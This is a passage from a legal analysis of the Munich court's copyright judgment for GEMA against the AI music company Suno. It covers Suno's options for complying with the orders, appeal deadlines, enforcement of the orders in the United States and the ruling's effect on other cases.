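| Filter prompts and outputs | Continues | May become lawful if the filter works reliably | Unaffected |
| Move the existing models to servers abroad | Ends | Continues | Unaffected |
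| Withdraw versions 3.5 and 4 from Germany completely | Ends | Ends | Unaffected |
| Remove the songs from the existing models | Ends if the removal is complete | Ends if the removal is complete | Unaffected |
| Replace the models with ones trained without the songs | Ends | Ends | Complies |

A filter is the cheapest measure, but it only controls what users can enter or receive, so the copy in the model's parameters remains.

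The most reliable way for Suno to comply quickly with the German orders is to withdraw both versions from Germany. It would have to remove them from German servers and stop users in Germany from accessing them on servers elsewhere. If its late claim that no parameters remain on German servers is true, it may already comply with the ban on storage. The chamber held that such a statement could not replace a formal promise to stop, backed by a contractual penalty. Only such a promise removes the presumption that an infringer will repeat the infringement.

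Removing the songs from an existing model would be harder to verify. A developer can adjust the parameters until the model no longer produces "Forever Young" in response to ordinary prompts, but this does not prove that the song is gone. GEMA used generated tracks to prove the copy, so if nobody could obtain such a track from the altered model, GEMA might be unable to prove a breach even if part of the song remained. For the unaltered models, GEMA already has the court's finding and would mainly need to show that Suno still stores them in Germany.

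Retraining would deal with the cause, but leaving out six audio files would not be enough because the order protects compositions. Suno would also have to find live recordings and cover versions of the same songs. The titles and lyrics in its training bundles would help identify them, although some covers change the words or have misleading labels. A new model could also learn the songs indirectly if Suno trained it on tracks its old models generated.

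Suno could also take a licence, as the chamber suggested. The chamber did not address a problem that the reasoning on co-authors creates for licensing the two Alphaville songs. If Gold and Lloyd could not grant exclusive AI rights without the third author, their supplementary agreements alone do not allow GEMA to license the songs to Suno. GEMA would also need the third author's agreement, or a standard contract with him that already covers AI.

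Suno's partnership with Warner predates the ruling. It would not replace a GEMA licence, because a record company's permission to use its recordings does not by itself cover compositions that GEMA administers.

### Is the judgment final?

RAUE (2026), the law firm that represented GEMA, said on 31 July that the judgment was not yet final. The same day, Suno told Music Business Worldwide that the ruling mischaracterised how its technology works, how people use it and how US law applies. These would be natural grounds for an appeal, especially as the chamber had refused to appoint experts on the technology and on US law.

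An appeal would go to the Higher Regional Court Munich, where OpenAI's appeal against GEMA is already pending. Suno has one month to appeal after it formally receives the full written judgment. If it has not received the judgment within five months of the ruling, the month starts then, so the latest possible deadline is around the end of January 2027. If Suno received the judgment in August or September, the deadline passed in the autumn, and the judgment is final unless Suno appealed in time.

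In their statements of 31 July, Suno said only that it was considering an appeal, and GEMA did not announce that it would enforce the orders. According to the chamber, Suno had not switched off versions 3.5 and 4 at that point. There is no public confirmation of whether Suno has since withdrawn them from Germany, whether GEMA has provided security, or whether the two sides have begun licence talks.

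An appeal would not automatically suspend the injunction. Suno could ask the higher court to suspend it, usually in return for providing security of its own. GEMA also has a reason to be cautious, because if it enforces the provisional judgment and a higher court overturns it, GEMA must compensate Suno. If 5% of Suno's $300 million annual revenue came from Germany, the €450,000 in security for the three German parts of the injunction would equal about two weeks of German revenue. GEMA's liability could be far higher than the security if Suno had to leave the German market for a year.

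### Would an American court enforce the orders?

GEMA's supervisory board chairman, Ralf Weigand, said after the ruling that the society can now enforce its rights in countries including the United States. But the chamber noted that a state may enforce a judgment abroad only with the other state's consent. The Munich court could fine Suno for training on the songs in Massachusetts, but German authorities could collect the money only from assets they can seize.

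To collect in the United States, GEMA would need an American court to recognise the judgment. Many states have laws that make this fairly easy for foreign awards of money, but those laws generally exclude fines and do not cover injunctions. GEMA cannot yet use this procedure for the damages order either, because the order does not specify a sum. A later award for a fixed amount would be more likely to be recognised.

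An American judge can enforce a foreign injunction out of respect for the foreign court, but usually has discretion to refuse. Suno would probably repeat its argument from the German case that the Munich court lacked jurisdiction over training in the United States. It could add that a federal court in Massachusetts is already considering whether Suno's training was fair use. A judge might reasonably hesitate to enforce a German court's answer to an unresolved question of American law.

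GEMA's general counsel, Kai Welp, asked European lawmakers to help ensure that AI companies cannot avoid liability by moving to countries that do not respect copyright.

### The effect on other cases

Even a final judgment would bind only GEMA and Suno, and only for these claims. A record company or another composer would have to bring a separate lawsuit, and GEMA might have to do the same for other songs. Other German judges may follow the chamber's reasoning, but a first-instance ruling does not oblige them to.

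The same is true in Denmark, where the collecting society Koda has brought its own copyright claim against Suno. Danish judges apply national law based on the same EU directives, so they can use the Munich court's reasoning about copies in a model.
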